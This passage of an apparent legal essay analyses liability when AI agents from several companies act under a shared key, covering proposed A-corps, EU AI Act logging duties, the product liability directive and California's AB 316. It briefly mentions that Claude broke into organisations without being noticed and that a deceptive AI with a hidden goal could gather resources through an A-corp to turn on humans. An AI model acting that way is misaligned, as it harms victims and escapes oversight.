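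In a 2026 post on the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website, Srinivasan argues that current liability rules assume one AI system with one identifiable developer, directed by a person who authorised it. Suppose company X's agent hands a task to company Y's, which calls company Z's, and harm results from the combination. No human chose that combination. Srinivasan finds a problem with each of three doctrines:

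- The rules for defective components assume that someone selected the parts in advance. Here the first agent selects them during the task, so it is unclear whether X counts as the assembler.
- Vicarious liability needs a principal who authorised the act, and that authority becomes hard to trace once agents delegate across companies.
- Joint liability could apply, but without a record of what passed between the agents, a court has no evidence for dividing the fault.

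She proposes mandatory logs at every handoff, a standard identity linking each agent to its developer, and explicit rules for dividing liability. One option is to presume, unless evidence shows otherwise, that the developer of the coordinating agent is primarily responsible.

Her argument is strongest on evidence, because the victim cannot reconstruct a handoff that nobody recorded. It is weaker on legal doctrine, because joint and several liability exists partly so that a victim can be paid without first working out each wrongdoer's share. Although no human chose the combination of agents, someone at X chose to let an agent recruit helpers without supervision, which a court could find careless. Her remedies also focus on developers. If an operator gives a well-made agent excessive permissions, a log that names the developer points to the wrong company.

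### Thin identity, thick identity and a company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues compare thin identity, the link from an AI's action to its human principal, to the rules that require banks to tie transactions to customers. They argue that nobody can judge a human's negligence without first identifying the AI that acted and the person who sent it. This claim fits Alder, Birch and Cedar, but it is too strong for the retailer, which may have been careless about all forty runs.

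They think the law also needs thick identity so that it can penalise the agents themselves, because the principal may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, or may have taken every sensible precaution. They imagine a legal system that could punish only Walmart when one of its employees murdered people. The employee could easily prevent the murders but would have no legal reason to, and Walmart could rarely foresee them.

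No one has a reliable way to draw the boundaries between agents. Seventeen copies of a model may share one goal or compete, and an agent may continue after its model, instructions and memory have all changed. Arbel and colleagues want to avoid that problem by creating a legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. For Cedar it would work roughly like this:

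1. Cedar registers an A-corp. A public registry records its owner and the public keys that others need to check its signatures.
2. A managing AI receives the private key and issues limited tokens to other AIs. One may only read prices, while another may spend up to $100.
3. The supplier checks the signature and permission on each request against the registry.
4. If an agent uses a valid token to delete the stock records, the A-corp is liable. It cannot plead that the agent exceeded its authority, because the law would recognise no separate agent inside the A-corp.
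5. The supplier sues the A-corp and, if necessary, traces it to Cedar.

This provides thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to emerge because the A-corp can lose its assets. AIs need money and computing power to pursue their goals, so those in charge of an A-corp would share control only with AIs whose goals matched theirs. A-corps that chose badly would lose lawsuits, run out of money and disappear. Courts would not have to decide whether a group of copies was one agent or many.

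The selection mechanism works only if harm leads to a penalty. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed that Claude had broken in. An A-corp whose agents did similar undetected damage would survive and might prosper. It is also unclear how well agents would respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation of legal incentives and point to agents that work around technical obstacles, but a failed command gives an agent immediate feedback, whereas a lawsuit may come years later.

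An A-corp might also have too little money to compensate a victim. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so the owners would normally lose only what they had invested. If Cedar's A-corp held $10,000, the supplier would be $80,000 short. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold owners liable if their company had too little capital or served to hide fraud, and that the law could expand this liability if experience showed a need. They also expect registration costs to discourage owners from creating a new A-corp for every agent.

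They do not expect voluntary adoption to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle could not have checked its credentials beforehand, and some businesses prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They would eventually require agents to present credentials and businesses to check them, and might make businesses that failed to check jointly liable. They compare this to a card payment, where the shop sees a valid card and only the bank knows the customer. This comparison seems to conflict with their insistence that ownership be publicly recorded.

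The most serious objection that proponents of A-corps address is that these entities would give a deceptive AI the resources to turn on humans later. They argue that such an AI would seek resources anyway, and that legal authorities can monitor and confiscate assets held in a registered entity. They also think that other A-corps would have reason to oppose it because they benefit from a stable legal order. This second reply is weaker if the A-corps all run on similar models with the same hidden goal.

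### The law in December 2026

No jurisdiction has adopted A-corps, and the logging rules closest to Srinivasan's proposal are not yet in force. *Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The requirement covers events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. The article lists specific fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match, only for certain biometric systems, and none of these fields records which of several agents acted.

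The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product-safety laws, such as medical devices. Companies that deploy these systems will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. An agent that compares wholesale prices would probably not be high-risk, so Alder, Birch and Cedar would not have this duty. Six months may also be too short, as the break-in that Anthropic missed from January until August shows.

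The July amendments also allow the EU's AI Office to order some operators to retain data. This power covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. But the office may use the information it collects only to enforce the AI Act, so a retention order would not by itself give the supplier evidence for a claim.

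The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) on defective products gives some victims more help. It counts software as a product and covers products marketed after 8 December 2026. The manufacturer is liable even if it was not at fault, and a company can count as the manufacturer if it sells an agent under its own brand or develops one for its own use. Free open-source software developed outside a business is exempt.

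A claimant with a plausible case can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If the defendant does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant may rebut either presumption. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them.

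These rules help much less when agents share a key. The presumptions cover whether a product was defective and whether the defect caused the damage, but not whose product it was. The disclosure duty covers evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a company that never kept a log may have nothing to disclose.

The supplier also cannot claim under the directive, which compensates only natural persons and does not cover damage to property or data used professionally. A consumer could claim if an agent deleted their family photographs, but not if their agent made a bad trade, because lost money alone does not count as damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's approach, which leaves an AI agent's losses with the client. The directive forbids contracts that exclude its protection, but this ban does not apply to losses outside its scope, such as those from a bad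 trade.

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported five days before the deadline that Austria's government had not yet sent parliament a bill. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims, including some that the adopted directive excludes. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, and reports renewed calls for legislation after recent incidents with AI agents. Parties in the parliament's centrist majority disagree about reviving such rules, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

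Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was pursuing private aims, but a company in California cannot make the equivalent argument about its agent. When three companies' systems interact, the law's wording denies all three this defence, although Srinivasan objects that it does not specify which of them loses it. Her underlying point is still right, because AB 316 does not divide liability among them. They can also still dispute causation and blame one another, so Alder can argue that the agent was Cedar's.

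Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Srinivasan describes it as the first government framework specifically for such systems. It advises organisations to give agents their own identities, tied to a supervising person or department, which would prevent much of the problem. But the framework is voluntary and does not give victims a right to compensation.

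### Should whoever chose the shared identity pay?

None of these laws would make Alder pay simply because it shared its key. A legislator could go further and presume that whoever chose a shared identity is responsible for harm done under it, unless their records identify someone else. Under that rule, Alder would owe the supplier $90,000 unless it could show that the agent belonged to Birch or Cedar.

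The EU's product liability directive contains a close precedent. A victim who cannot identify a manufacturer or other responsible company in the EU can ask the shop or other distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does not answer within a month becomes liable itself. Distributors therefore have good reason to know where their goods came from, but they don't have to inspect what customers do with them.

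One objection to this rule is that Alder may be innocent. In the example, there is a 50% chance that another company's agent deleted the records, so without logs showing which agent did it, the rule makes an innocent company pay an average of $45,000 per incident. Innocent companies pay more under market-share liability, which always charges two companies whose agents did nothing. Together they pay an average of $55,800, if the shares of requests match the probabilities. If nobody pays, the supplier loses $90,000. Until such logs exist, some innocent party bears much of the cost under every rule.

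The case for the presumption therefore depends on whether it leads companies to keep good records. Suppose it does, and Alder's records identify the right company in 85% of incidents, the wrong one in 5% and nobody in 10%. The average charge to an innocent company falls to

0.10 × $45,000 + 0.05 × $90,000 = $9,000.

Wrong records are half as common as missing ones but account for half of this, because a wrong record always points to an innocent company. As the British police cases showed, people readily believe a lookup that returns a single name. Alder would also have a financial motive to produce a record blaming Cedar. Cedar must therefore be able to see and challenge the record, and a court should give little weight to a log that only Alder could have written or altered.

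In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. The California Supreme Court required the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him to explain what had happened. At the retrial, those who had been present testified that they saw nothing that could have caused the injury, and the court held them liable. The rule gave them a strong reason to speak, but anyone who knew nothing had no explanation to give. The presumption is fairer in this respect because it falls on the company that could have arranged for a record beforehand.

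This liability would hurt small operators most. Suppose another company's agent has a 1% chance each year of doing $90,000 of damage to a supplier under Alder's key. Without records, Alder expects to pay $900 a year. Records that would clear it nine times out of ten reduce that to $90, so they are worth up to $810 a year. If Alder has only $20,000 to lose, they are worth just $180 a year, and it may not keep them. If the damage then occurred, the supplier would recover at most $20,000 and Alder would be ruined. Compulsory insurance would protect the supplier but might cost more than some small operators could afford. Exempting them would return the loss to the supplier.

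The presumption is easier to justify when it applies to a platform that puts thousands of customers behind one account. The platform designed the arrangement, has customer records for billing, and can spread the cost of logs and insurance. The product directive again offers a partial model, since it lets a manufacturer agree not to seek reimbursement from a small firm that supplied defective software. The victim's rights stay the same, and the larger company bears the cost.

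Some limits would make the rule fairer. It should cover only compensation, because a criminal conviction requires proof of what the defendant did. Alder should be able to rebut it with any reliable evidence, including proof that someone stole the key despite reasonable security. The rule should not apply if the supplier issued only one key and refused requests for more, or if it received an identifier for each company and discarded it, because the supplier would then be responsible for the difficulty in telling the companies apart.

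With those limits, the presumption seems reasonable for businesses that could easily have used separate keys. Alder could ask the supplier for three keys and give one to each company. The supplier's records would then show whose agent had deleted the stock data, so Alder would not need an elaborate log.
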